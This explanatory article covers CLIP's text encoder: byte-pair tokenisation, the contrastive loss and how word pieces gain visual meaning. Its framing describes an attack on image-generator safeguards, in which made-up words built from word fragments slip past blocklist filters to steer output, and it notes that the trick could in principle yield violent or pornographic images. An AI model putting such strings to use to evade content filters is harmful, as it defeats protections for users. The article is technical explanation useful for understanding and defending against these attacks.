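# How CLIP's text encoder links pieces of words to images, and why made-up words exploit the link

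## What CLIP's text encoder does and where it is used

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One turns a text into a list of numbers, and the other turns an image into a list of the same length. Training on captioned pictures makes the two lists similar when the text and picture match. Image search, image labelling and many image generators use CLIP.

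CLIP's text encoder also gives usable results for strings that are not words. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) tested DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that relies on CLIP. The prompt "uccoisegeljaros", which joins pieces of the words for "birds" in four languages, produced pictures of birds. A filter that compares prompts with a list of forbidden words would miss a made-up string like this. Millière was concerned that the same trick could, in principle, produce violent or pornographic images on services that try to block them.

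### Tokens, embeddings and the shared space

A neural network computes with numbers, so a fixed program called the tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens. Each token is a whole word or a piece of one, and has a number in a list of roughly 49,000 entries. CLIP's tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by joining smaller pieces according to a ranked list of pairs. Common words usually have their own entry. An unfamiliar string is split into several shorter pieces, each of which appeared in other words during training.

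Every entry in the list has an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that training adjusts. The same word also covers the vectors that come out at the far end of the networks, one for a whole text or a whole image. Those output vectors are what CLIP compares, and it compares them by direction. The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

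Here *u·v* is the dot product (the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers), and the double bars mean a vector's length. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

To compare a text with a picture in this way, CLIP must map both into one space. Its text encoder and image encoder have separate weights and don't exchange information while they run. The text encoder is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies chatbots. The image encoder is either an older kind of vision network or a transformer that treats square patches of the picture as its tokens. Each encoder ends by projecting its result to the same number of dimensions, which is 512 in the default configuration documented by Hugging Face, the main public repository of AI models. These dimensions form the shared space, in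 which positions have no meaning until the encoders are trained.

### The training objective

Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained its image and text encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs, in batches of 32,768. They computed the cosine between every image and every text in a batch, over a billion cosines per batch, and scored the model on finding the right text for each image and the right image for each text.

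Write *N* for the number of pairs in the batch and *s<sub>ij</sub>* for the cosine between the embedding of image *i* and the embedding of text *j*, so that *s<sub>ii</sub>* belongs to a true pair. Let *α* be a scale factor, a single positive number that multiplies every cosine. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\alpha s_{ik}}}+\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\alpha s_{ki}}}\right]$$

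The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct text for image *i* among the *N* candidate texts in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the correct image for text *i* among the *N* candidate images. The index *k* runs over the candidates. The loss is called symmetric because both directions count equally. A model that spread its probability evenly over 32,768 candidates would have a loss of about 10.4, and a perfect model's loss would approach zero.

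CLIP's only supervision is the pairing of images with captions, as *Generative Models* (2026) points out. Nobody labels the objects in the pictures or marks which part of a caption names which object. The loss formula doesn't refer to words either. It uses only one vector for each text, so any string the encoder turns into a vector has a place in the embedding space.

The scale factor strongly affects the model's behavior. Radford and colleagues started it at 1/0.07, about 14.3, trained it with the model's other parameters, and capped it at 100. OpenAI's *CLIP* code returns cosines multiplied by 100, so the released models use the maximum value.

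Take one image and two candidate texts, with cosines of 0.30 and 0.25. At a scale of 100 the scores are 30 and 25. The probability of the first text is

$$\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{25}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5}}\approx 0.993$$

or 99.3%. At the starting scale of 14.3 the same two cosines would give only about 67%. In angles, the gap between 0.30 and 0.25 is about three degrees. Every further 0.01 of cosine multiplies the odds by *e*, roughly 2.7. If the first text is the right one, the image adds only 0.007 to its side of the loss, before averaging. If the right text is the one at 0.25, it adds about 5.

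Small differences in cosine similarity can produce large differences in CLIP's probabilities. In an example on OpenAI's code page, CLIP compares a picture with the texts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and gives "a diagram" 99.28% of the probability. The probabilities imply that the picture's cosine similarity with "a diagram" is only about 0.055 higher than with "a dog". In a second example, with a hundred candidate labels, CLIP gives "snake" 65% and "sweet pepper" 4%, although their cosine similarities differ by less than 0.03.

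So a made-up word's embedding only has to tilt a few degrees towards pictures of birds for CLIP to rank them well ahead of most other things, even if it doesn't nearly match the embedding of "bird". This may not carry over to image generators, which use the text encoder's vectors directly instead of ranking matches between text and images. How much a small tilt changes a generator's output depends on its training.

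### Inside the text encoder

The text encoder that Radford and colleagues describe has 12 layers. Its input begins with a start token and closes with an end token. The encoder adds a vector to each token's embedding based only on the token's position, which helps it tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Each layer in turn then updates every token's vector.

The updating relies mostly on attention. For each position, attention gives a weight to each position it has access to, based on how well the current position's "query" vector matches that position's "key" vector. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of a third vector from each of those positions, and mixes the sum into the current position's own vector.

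Each position in CLIP's text encoder can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Radford and colleagues chose this design so that they could start the encoder from an existing language model or add text prediction as a side task in training, though they left both for later work. When a word is split into several pieces, the vector for the second piece can include information from the first, but the vector for the first piece is the same whatever follows it. Only the vectors for the last piece and the positions after it can include information from the whole word.

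The end token comes last, which suits its vector to summarising the text. CLIP takes this vector from the top layer, normalises it and projects it into the shared space. The result is the text embedding *T*, whose cosines with image embeddings enter the loss. The loss doesn't directly use the final vectors at the other positions, but image generators such as the open model Stable Diffusion use the full set, called the per-token output.

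OpenAI's code limits the sequence to 77 tokens, including the start and end tokens, which leaves 75 for the text itself (the 2021 paper gives the limit as 76). That is plenty for a caption or any made-up word, but tight for the long, detailed prompts people now write for image generators. This is one reason researchers have looked for other encoders.

### What people use it for

CLIP first drew attention for labelling images without further training. OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement stressed that a user need only supply the names of the categories. The user puts each name into a template such as "a photo of a ...", encodes the resulting sentences and the image, and picks the sentence whose encoding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with a thousand categories. That matched the original ResNet-50,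 a well-known image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures, none of which CLIP used. The procedure doesn't check whether a category name is a real word, so one can put a made-up word in the template and see which pictures it selects.

Retrieval works the same way at larger scale. A search service encodes its whole image collection once and stores the vectors. It then encodes each text query and returns the images whose vectors have the highest cosines with the query's vector. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) cites this kind of search as an advantage over training a full encoder-decoder network, because that network's image embeddings do not line up directly with language.

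The third use is steering image generators. Developers usually freeze the weights of a finished text encoder and train the generator to produce pictures from its output, which saves them from having to teach the generator language. The generator also inherits the encoder's associations, including those for strings that nobody intended as input. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, call CLIP's plug-and-play character a double-edged sword because an attacker can search for a harmful input on CLIP alone and then use it against a system built on CLIP. Their list of uses also includes large multimodal models, which are chatbots that accept pictures. These typically borrow the image encoder, so odd behaviour of the text encoder matters less there.

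### CLIP-type models in 2026

CLIP is old by the field's standards, but its basic recipe has lasted. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) recounts how later models changed the data, the loss or the size while keeping the two encoders. OpenCLIP scaled training to billions of image-text pairs. SigLIP replaced the comparison among all candidates in a batch with a separate yes-or-no judgement on each pair, which scales better, and SigLIP 2 combined several losses.

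OpenAI's original weights are still heavily used too. A 2026 Hugging Face listing shows 33 million downloads for ViT-L/14, the larger of the common versions. In a slightly earlier listing, the same model had 28.8 million, while no version of the much newer MetaCLIP 2 had reached 50,000. Friedman (2026), in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, explains that the figure covers only the previous 30 days and counts requests for files, so one automated pipeline can account for a great many downloads. The counts are decent evidence that a lot of running software still loads CLIP, but they are a poor guide to how many people use it.

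Newer image generators depend less on CLIP. Early versions of Stable Diffusion relied on its text encoder alone. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe what later models use in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*. Stable Diffusion 3 combines two CLIP text encoders with T5, a language model that Google trained on text only. FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, uses T5 for the per-token vectors and CLIP only for a single summary vector. The version of FLUX.2 that Spingarn and colleagues tested uses a large language model, Qwen3, and no CLIP at all.

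The main reason for the change is that CLIP's text encoder handles sentence structure poorly. Several studies that Spingarn and colleagues cite found it largely insensitive to word order, even though its position vectors give it that information. *GRAN-TED* (2025) adds that language models are better at following instructions and at handling combinations of objects and attributes. These weaknesses concern whole sentences and are not evidence that CLIP is bad at linking a single word, or a piece of one, with a visual appearance.

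Comparisons of encoders fit that reading. *i1* (2026), an openly published recipe for an image generator, compared T5Gemma, a text encoder from Google's Gemma family, with FG-CLIP 2, a recent CLIP-type model. T5Gemma did better when each was used alone, but the best combination the researchers found used two T5Gemma encoders and FG-CLIP 2 together.

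## How the tokeniser cuts text into pieces

CLIP's tokeniser is a short program with a fixed table of pieces and a fixed list of rules for joining them. It has no dictionary, so "uccoisegeljaros" goes through the same steps as "birds". *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that a tokeniser of this type always produces the same tokens for the same text. The tokens also never run across a space, so a made-up word breaks up the same way in every prompt.

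### Where the list of merges comes from

Byte-pair encoding began as a way to compress files. Gage (1994), in *A New Algorithm for Data Compression*, repeatedly replaced the most common pair of neighbouring bytes (units of data with 256 possible values) with a byte the file did not use. For example, ABABCABCD became XXCXCD and then XYYD. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted the method to split words for machine translation, so that a system with a fixed vocabulary could handle words outside it.

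In the version for words, the program learns from a list of words and how often each occurs. It splits every word into single characters and adds an end-of-word mark, written here as ·. It then counts how often each pair of neighbouring pieces occurs, joins the most common pair everywhere it appears, adds the joined piece to the vocabulary and counts again. Each join is called a merge, and a merge's rank is its place in the order. The user chooses only the number of merges.

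Sennrich and colleagues give a short program that learns ten merges from four words: "low" (5 occurrences), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). The pair e+s occurs nine times and no pair occurs more often, so the program merges it first. It then merges es+t, est+·, l+o and lo+w. By the eighth merge "newest" is a single piece. The tenth joins w and i, which leaves "widest" as wi, d and est·. The program chooses merges only by counting, so it produces both "est", the English superlative ending, and "wi", which is not a unit of English.

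The program cuts a new word by splitting it into characters, then applying its learned merges in rank order. In another example from the same paper, a tokeniser trained on "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" cuts the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er·".

### From a typed string to 77 numbers

OpenAI published the code of CLIP's tokeniser, and many other projects have copied it. One copy is OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmseg.utils.tokenizer*, part of a library for image segmentation.

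The program first cleans the text. It repairs garbled characters, then decodes HTML codes such as the one for "&", running the decoding twice in case the text was encoded twice. It shrinks every stretch of white space to one space and puts everything in lower case, so "Turkey" the country and "turkey" the bird become the same input.

Next the tokeniser splits the text into words using a fixed pattern that ignores context. A run of letters counts as a word, and so does a single digit or a run of other symbols. Seven English endings, such as 's and 'll, are also separate words. In the examples in *CLIP Byte Pair Encoding JavaScript Port*, "let's see here" becomes "let 's see here", and "abc123" becomes "abc 1 2 3". Under these rules "O'Reilly" becomes O, 're and illy, because its middle matches the ending of "they're". A hyphen also ends a run of letters, so "ice-cream" becomes three words.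 A made-up word containing only letters stays as one word.

The program then converts each word into bytes using UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, "é" takes two, most Chinese characters take three and most emoji take four. The program represents each byte with a printable character so that OpenAI can store the merge list as ordinary text. CLIP adds the end-of-word mark to the last byte of the word, whereas Sennrich and colleagues start with the mark as a separate symbol. The final letter of "cat" in CLIP is therefore t· from the start, a different piece from the t in "table".

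After that the merging begins. The program looks at all neighbouring pairs in the word, finds the one with the best rank on the list, joins it wherever it occurs and looks again. It stops when no remaining pair is on the list or only one piece is left. In condensed form the whole procedure is:

```
tokenise(text):
    text = lower_case(clean(text))
    output = [49406]                     # start token
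    for each word in split(text):
        pieces = the bytes of the word
        add the end-of-word mark to the last piece
        while a neighbouring pair is on the merge list:
            choose the pair with the lowest rank
            join it wherever it occurs in the word
        append the number of each piece to output
    append 49407 to output               # end token
    if output is longer than 77:
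        keep the first 76 numbers and add 49407
    fill output with zeros up to length 77
```

For "a painting of a cat", OpenAI's function returns 49406, 320, 3086, 539, 320, 2368, 49407 and then seventy zeros. Each word has its own vocabulary entry, so the caption uses five tokens plus the two special ones.

The number 0, which fills the space at the end, also stands for an exclamation mark without the end-of-word mark. This does no harm to CLIP itself, because the zeros come after the end token and no position can attend to later ones. Keras' *CLIPTokenizer* has an option to fill the space with copies of the end token instead. The choice may matter more for image generators that read the encoder's output at all 77 positions.

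Each number then selects one row in a table of embeddings. In the base model, the table has 49,408 rows of 512 values, about 25 million values in total. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* gives the size of that text encoder as 63 million parameters, so the table holds about 40% of them.

### Why there are 49,408 entries

The size of the vocabulary follows from the way the code builds it:

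| Token numbers | Entries | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 256 | single bytes |
| 256 to 511 | 256 | the same bytes with the end-of-word mark |
| 512 to 49,405 | 48,894 | one piece for each merge, in rank order |
| 49,406 and 49,407 | 2 | start token and end token |

The code gets the 48,894 merges by skipping the first line of the merge file and reading the next 49,152 − 256 − 2. Adding the four rows gives 49,408, the vocabulary size in both the Hugging Face and OpenCLIP documentation. The 2021 paper's total of 49,152 is 256 lower because, as the subtraction shows, it counts the 256 bytes once, while the code enters them twice.

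The first printable character on the byte list is the exclamation mark, with number 0, and the letter "a" comes 64 places later. With the end-of-word mark, "a" should therefore have the number 256 + 64 = 320, which is its number in OpenAI's output for the painting caption.

The tokeniser converts text to lower case before the merge loop, so it never uses the 52 vocabulary entries for the capital letters A to Z, with and without the end-of-word mark.

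This table is still in use. Ultralytics, a company that makes image-recognition software, includes code for SAM 3, Meta's 2025 model for outlining objects in pictures, in its software. The SAM 3 tokeniser takes the same slice of a merge file and has the same default length of 77 tokens.

### A worked example

CLIP's real merge list is too long to apply by hand. The following list of nine merges is invented, and no real tokeniser uses it:

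| Rank | Merge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + n· | on· |
| 2 | r + o | ro |
| 3 | e + r | er |
| 4 | i + n· | in· |
| 5 | h + er | her |
| 6 | h + e | he |
| 7 | b + in· | bin· |
| 8 | her + on· | heron· |
| 9 | ro + bin· | robin· |

Take the familiar word "heron" and the typing error "herom", in which someone has hit the key next to n:

| Step | "heron" | "herom" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | h, e, r, o, n· | h, e, r, o, m· |
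| 1 | h, e, r, on· (rank 1) | h, e, ro, m· (rank 2) |
| 2 | h, er, on· (rank 3) | he, ro, m· (rank 6) |
| 3 | her, on· (rank 5) | no pair left on the list |
| 4 | heron· (rank 8) | |

"Heron" ends as one token and "herom" as three, none of which appears at any stage in the left-hand column. Only the last letter is wrong, but it changes how the letters at the front of the word are grouped. In "heron" the o joins the n· first, which leaves the r free to join the e, and then the h joins them to form her. In "herom" there is no n·, so the o joins the r. The e can then join only the h, which makes he the first piece. A merge uses up letters that other merges need, so changing one letter can change the grouping elsewhere in the word.

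Under this list, only the second bird in the made-up words "robinheron" and "heronrobin" keeps its own token. In "robinheron", the o and n· at the end join first, then the r and o at the start, and the second half builds up to heron· as before. The first half stops at ro because the merges that would complete "robin" need an n with the end-of-word mark, and this n is in the middle of the word. The result is ro, b, i, n and heron·. Similarly, "heronrobin" becomes he, ro, n and robin·.

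CLIP's list contains thousands of merges without the end-of-word mark, so its pieces are often longer than those in the toy example. As in that example, the tokeniser may not cut a made-up word where fragments of real words were joined, and the same letters can get a different token at the front of the word than at the end.

### Why no string is unknown

CLIP's tokeniser can encode any text, so it needs no fallback for unknown words. Older translation systems worked with whole words and did need one, such as looking the word up in a bilingual dictionary. All text consists of bytes, and the tokeniser's vocabulary has entries for all 256 bytes, both with and without the end-of-word mark. Each merge joins two pieces into a new one, and the vocabulary also has an entry for the result of every merge on the list. Every piece in the word therefore has a number, wherever the loop stops. *Discovering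 the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022) obtained pictures of birds with the gibberish "apoploe vesrreaitais", which the tokeniser can encode like any other string.

The original method had two small gaps. Sennrich and colleagues started from characters, so a character absent from the training text had no entry in the vocabulary. A piece could also be missing if all its occurrences had been merged into larger pieces, as when "safeguar" always became "safeguard" in their data. They found no such pieces in their tests and said that undoing some merges would solve the problem.

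CLIP closes the first gap by using bytes and the second by keeping every intermediate piece. A programmer explains the choice of bytes in a code comment, which Towhee (2022) preserves in its copy. For a dataset of around ten billion tokens, a vocabulary based on whole characters would need about 5,000 of them for decent coverage, a large part of a typical 32,000-entry vocabulary.

The tokeniser never rejects a string or flags it as unusual. A misspelling, a Finnish word and a random run of consonants all reach the text encoder as valid numbers between the start and end tokens. At most, an unusual string produces more tokens than an ordinary word of the same length.

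### Cuts that follow frequency

Real output from CLIP's tokeniser shows how little the pieces owe to grammar. The token numbers of merged pieces follow the merge list, so subtracting 511 gives a piece's place on it:

| String | Token numbers | Places on the merge list |
|---|---|---|
| of | 539 | 28 |
| cat | 2368 | 1,857 |
| painting | 3086 | 2,575 |
| hello | 3306 | 2,795 |
| magnificent | 10724 | 10,213 |
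| magnificently | 9725, 2922 | 9,214 and 2,411 |
| bozuman | 647, 4091, 786 | 136, 3,580 and 275 |

"Of" comes very early because it is so common, and "magnificent" comes after ten thousand other merges. "Painting" is one token, although a grammarian would divide it into "paint" and "-ing". "Magnificently" becomes two tokens, and neither is the token for "magnificent", because that token includes an end-of-word mark and the adverb continues after the t. The encoder therefore receives two numbers unrelated to 10724, the number for "magnificent", and any resemblance it finds between the adjective and the adverb has to come from training.

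"Bozuman" is not an English word, and the tokeniser cuts it into three pieces. All three token numbers are above 511, so each piece comes from a merge and has at least two letters. The word has seven letters, so two pieces must have two letters and one must have three. The cut is probably bo, zu, man·, but bo, zum, an· and boz, um, an· would also fit the numbers.

Sennrich and colleagues tried cutting German words where a linguist would, using a compound splitter, hyphenation rules and a program that searches for meaningful word parts. They rejected these methods because each shrank the vocabulary only moderately and still left unknown words. They acknowledged that some of their own cuts don't make sense either, in that the pieces don't always translate separately. This was acceptable for their purpose because their translation models coped well with words cut into too many pieces.

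A word of *n* letters has *n* − 1 gaps, each of which may or may not be cut, so there are 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> ways to divide it, or 16 for the five letters of "heron". The merge list always selects the same one, so CLIP was trained on only that division wherever the word was spelled correctly in a caption. A typing error changes the division. For example, *TokSuite* (2025) shows that the tokeniser of the language model Comma cuts "doctor" into do and ctor, but "doctro" into doc and tro. *TokSuite* found that such errors tend to do more harm to tokenisers with many whole-word entries than to those that use small pieces throughout, because one wrong character breaks a familiar token into an unfamiliar combination. CLIP's tokeniser looks more like the vulnerable kind, since it has single tokens for words as long as "magnificent".

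Different tokenisers can also split the same word differently, since each has its own merge list. *ZeroCap* (2021), which uses CLIP to steer a language model towards a fitting caption, reports that the language model's tokeniser splits "zebra" into zeb and ra. CLIP's tokeniser may split it differently. The system described zebras as striped animals because it failed to pick the token zeb. Text encoders that have since replaced CLIP's in image generators have their own tokenisers, so they may receive the same made-up word in quite different pieces.

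The vocabulary keeps all the intermediate pieces, including many that are steps towards a longer word and seldom appear on their own in correctly spelled text. *LiteToken* (2026), a study of such leftovers in language models, gives the example of "assembly", which is normally one token. If it is misspelled "asssembly", the tokeniser can split it into "ass" and "sembly". "Sembly" has its own number and embedding, but it occurs so rarely that training has had few chances to adjust the embedding. In CLIP, a made-up word can also be split into pieces of this kind.

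## How pieces of words acquire visual meaning in training

Before training, each row of CLIP's embedding table holds small random numbers, so the row for "cat" has no more to do with cats than the row for "of". Tokens get their visual meaning from the captioned images, through the training loss. One derivative and one use of the chain rule are enough to show how a caption changes a single row.

### The push on one caption

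Let *T<sub>j</sub>* be the embedding of caption *j*, and let *I*<sub>1</sub> to *I<sub>N</sub>* be the embeddings of the images in the batch. All have length 1, so the cosine *s<sub>kj</sub>* is simply the dot product *I<sub>k</sub>·T<sub>j</sub>*. Half of the contrastive loss scores the model on finding the right image for each caption. For caption *j* that part is

$$\ell_j=-\alpha s_{jj}+\log\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\alpha s_{kj}}$$

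The derivative of *s<sub>kj</sub>* with respect to *T<sub>j</sub>* is *I<sub>k</sub>*. Training moves the caption in the direction that lowers the loss, which is the negative of the gradient:

$$-\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial T_j}=\alpha\Big(I_j-\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_{kj}I_k\Big)=\alpha\,(1-p_{jj})\,(I_j-\bar I_j)$$

Here *p<sub>kj</sub>* is the probability the model gives to image *k* as the match for caption *j*. The vector *Ī<sub>j</sub>* is an average of the other images in the batch, each weighted by its share of the probability given to wrong images. So the caption moves towards its own image and away from a blend of the images the model confuses with that image. If the model already gives the right image nearly all the probability, 1 − *p<sub>jj</sub>* is close to zero and the caption hardly moves.

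The other half of the loss, which trains CLIP to match each image to its caption, adds a similar push. It moves the caption towards its own image and away from every other image, in proportion to the probability CLIP assigns to this caption for that image. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) describes both halves as pulling matched embeddings closer and pushing the rest of the batch away. CLIP rescales every text embedding to length 1, so only the part of the push at right angles to *T<sub>j</sub>* has any effect.

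An invented batch of three images illustrates the weighting. The caption is "a heron in the reeds", and its cosines are 0.30 with its own photograph, 0.28 with one of a stork and 0.15 with one of a lorry. At the final scale of 100, the heron gets 88% of the probability, the stork 12% and the lorry about three parts in ten million. The push is then almost exactly "heron minus stork", and the lorry has almost no effect. At the starting scale of 14.3, the same cosines give 54%, 40% and 6%, so the lorry makes up about a seventh of the average that the caption moves away from. Early in training, then, nearly every image in the batch affects the caption's update. Later, the update depends mostly on wrong images that almost match the caption, which a batch of 32,768 images usually contains.

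### From the caption to a row of the table

The text embedding depends on the rows of the caption's tokens, so the push passes back through the encoder to those rows. Write *e<sub>v</sub>* for the row of token *v*, and *t<sub>jm</sub>* for the token at position *m* of caption *j*. Let *J<sub>jm</sub>* be the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in *T<sub>j</sub>* when the vector entering at position *m* changes a little. The chain rule gives

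$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_v}=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \sum_{m:\,t_{jm}=v}J_{jm}^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial T_j}$$

The inner sum runs only over positions where token *v* occurs, so it is empty for a caption without that token. The loss therefore updates a token's row only through captions that contain the token.

The formula has no term for words, and each token has one row however many words it occurs in. The tokeniser splits "magnificently" into tokens 9725 and 2922. Any other word whose tokens include 2922 trains the same row, and "magnificently" uses the result, even if the two words have nothing else in common.

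Suppose the encoder only added up the rows of a caption's tokens. The matrix *J* would then be the identity, and each row would accumulate the pushes from every caption that contains its token. If a piece occurred in a hundred captions, ninety for pictures of herons and ten for pictures of lorries, its row would end up pointing mostly toward herons. If the hundred captions described a hundred unrelated things, the pushes would largely cancel, and the row would not point toward any particular subject.

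In the real encoder, layers of attention make *J* depend on the whole caption, so the same token can receive quite different pushes in "crane over the harbour" and "crane in the marsh". Training on each caption also updates the layers' own weights. Most of the visual knowledge could in principle sit in those layers, with the rows serving as little more than labels. The optimiser also shrinks every row slightly at each step and keeps moving rows for a while in the direction of their recent updates.

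The training objective determines which captions can change a token's embedding through the loss, but measurements are needed to show how much they change it and whether the result amounts to visual meaning.

A token that seldom occurs in training should end up with a poorly trained row, and research on language models supports this prediction. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) developed automatic tests for such under-trained tokens and found that these tokens can make a language model hallucinate or produce garbled text. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes the problem to the same cause, too few occurrences to form a stable embedding. This is evidence by analogy, because language models are trained with a different loss, but the relevant step, looking up a row by token number, is the same in CLIP.

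### Word vectors in CLIP and GPT-2

CLIP's loss uses only the end token's vector. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) accordingly describes the other tokens' role as largely implicit. This raises the question of whether the training signal organises the vectors for individual words at all.

*Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) compares CLIP's text encoder with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model trained only to predict the next word. The two are a good match because CLIP's encoder follows GPT-2's design, though it has only about half as many parameters as the small GPT-2 in the comparison. Wolfe and Caliskan fed each model single words, took the vector of each word's last piece, and checked whether pairs of words that people judge similar also have similar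 vectors. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the model and the human raters put the pairs in the same order.

| Test | CLIP, best layer | GPT-2, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| RG-65 (65 noun pairs) | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| WordSim-353 (353 related pairs) | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| SimLex-999 (nouns, verbs, adjectives) | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| SimVerb-3500 (3,500 verb pairs) | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The 0.88 was a record for a method that learns from text collections. Wolfe and Caliskan put a start token before each word, which raised GPT-2's scores. Without it, GPT-2 scored only 0.09 on the noun pairs. CLIP also beat GPT-2 vectors that earlier researchers had improved by averaging each word's vectors over 100,000 contexts, which may be a fairer test of a model trained on running text than isolated words. The one exception was the verb test, where the two were level. Pictures may show the meanings of verbs less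 well, though verb similarity is a hard test for most models.

Word vectors also differ in direction much more in CLIP, which is trained on pictures, than in GPT-2. The average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words is 0.24 in CLIP's top layer, compared with 0.96 in GPT-2's, where nearly all of them point the same way. CLIP's vectors are more spread out even though the loss isn't applied to them directly.

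Wolfe and Caliskan could not tell which feature of the training was responsible for their results. Any contrastive loss trains a model to tell its examples apart, so a purely textual one might produce the same spread. Their results also concern vectors inside the network. CLIP's best score on the noun pairs came at layer 8, after several layers had processed the embedding row, so the test does not show how much information the row held at the start.

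### What a single row can hold

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced Textual Inversion, a method for teaching a trained image generator a new token. The user supplies three to five photographs of an object, such as a particular teapot. The method adds the token and fills its row in the embedding table with a copy of the row for a rough description, such as "sculpture" or "cat". It then puts the token into neutral sentences like "A photo of ..." and adjusts the row over 5,000 steps so that the generator reconstructs the photographs. All other weights in the text encoder and the generator stay frozen.

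One row, a single vector at the input, was enough for the frozen network to draw the teapot with details of its pattern that human descriptions of up to 30 words had missed. The network could also place a learned object in new scenes or restyle it.

The generator in that experiment used a BERT-type text encoder, trained together with the generator. Later work repeated the procedure on CLIP with mixed results. *Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval with Textual Inversion* (2023) adjusted a new row until CLIP's text embedding matched the embedding of a given image. The match succeeded, but the row drifted into sparse regions of the token space, unlike those used in CLIP's training, and it combined badly with other tokens. The paper addressed this by training the new row on sentences that a small GPT model had written about related real concepts, so that the row had to work together with other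 words.

*Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) found the same weakness in Stable Diffusion with a frozen CLIP encoder. The learned token reproduced a teapot's structure and texture, but prompts for the teapot on a beach and on a sink gave almost the same picture. The learned row was more than 50 times as long as the average row it was compared with.

So a row can carry detailed visual content, but the rows an optimiser finds this way lie far from the rows that training produced. Textual Inversion shows that CLIP's encoder responds to visual information in a row, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training put such information there.

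A comparison by Gal and colleagues also suggests that contrastive training gives a word only enough visual content to tell its pictures from others. An earlier method, PALAVRA, learns new tokens in CLIP partly with a contrastive goal, which separates the object from other candidates. Its tokens worked for finding an object among pictures but lacked the detail needed to draw it. This fits the formula for the push, since a caption stops moving once it matches its own image better than the other images in the batch, and training then adds no further detail.

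### Concepts rebuilt from vocabulary tokens

If ordinary rows have visual content, one should be able to mix a concept from them. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, tried this on Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose text encoder is a CLIP model from the OpenCLIP project. For each concept, such as "a president", their method, called Conceptor, works as follows:

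1. Stable Diffusion generates 100 images of the concept.
2. A small network takes the row of each vocabulary token and returns a weight for it, zero or larger.
3. The weighted sum of the rows, *w\** = Σ *α<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>*, becomes an artificial token.
4. The researchers add noise to the 100 images, and the generator has to predict that noise when its prompt is "a photo of a" followed by the artificial token. The error trains the small network.
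5. An extra term in the loss favours mixtures that a few tokens dominate, and the final mixture keeps the 50 tokens with the largest weights.

This procedure changes no rows, so the mixture can only use what training had already stored. This removes the main doubt about Textual Inversion.

Across 188 concepts, the images made from the mixtures had an average CLIP similarity of 86.2 to the original images, compared with 83.0 for the best alternative method. On FID, which measures the distance between two sets of images (lower is better), the mixtures scored 9.8 and the next best method 18.2. Two sets of images made from the original prompts scored 7.1. The choice of tokens was fairly stable. With new training images and a new starting point, about 80% of the top ten tokens were chosen again for concrete concepts and 72% for abstract ones.

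In a control experiment, Chefer and colleagues dropped the small network and adjusted every token's weight separately. For a set of professions, the similarity score fell from 87.0 to 78.0. The network computes a token's weight from its row, which can only help if tokens with similar rows need similar weights. The drop therefore suggests that the table has this kind of order, although the separate weights may just have needed more training.

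The mixtures contain several kinds of link:

| Concept | Some of its tokens | What links them |
|---|---|---|
| camel | giraffe, cashmere | skin colour and texture come from "cashmere" |
| sweet peppers | pepper, fingers | the shape comes from "fingers" |
| painter | Monet, Picasso | well-known examples |
| crane | stork | second meaning of the word |
| big apple | apple | second meaning of the phrase |
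| bridge | link | a solid joint between the two sides |

For "crane", the generator draws a building crane, but when Chefer and colleagues turn down the weight of "stork", the structure of the machine changes. The bird and the machine are spelled the same, so they share tokens, and captions about both trained the same rows. The generator combines the two meanings in an image with the look of the machine and the shape of the bird. "Drake", which appears among the tokens for "rapper", is similar because the tokeniser lower-cases text, leaving one row for the musician and the male duck.

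Links through spelling alone are harder to find. The nearest candidate is "Weekend", also in the mixture for "rapper". It presumably stands for the singer The Weeknd. Captions that misspelled his name as "Weekend" would have trained that word's row on his pictures. In that case the row learned the association as usual, from captions that contained its token, and not from the similar spelling. Chefer and colleagues stress links of shape, texture and colour that go beyond the text.

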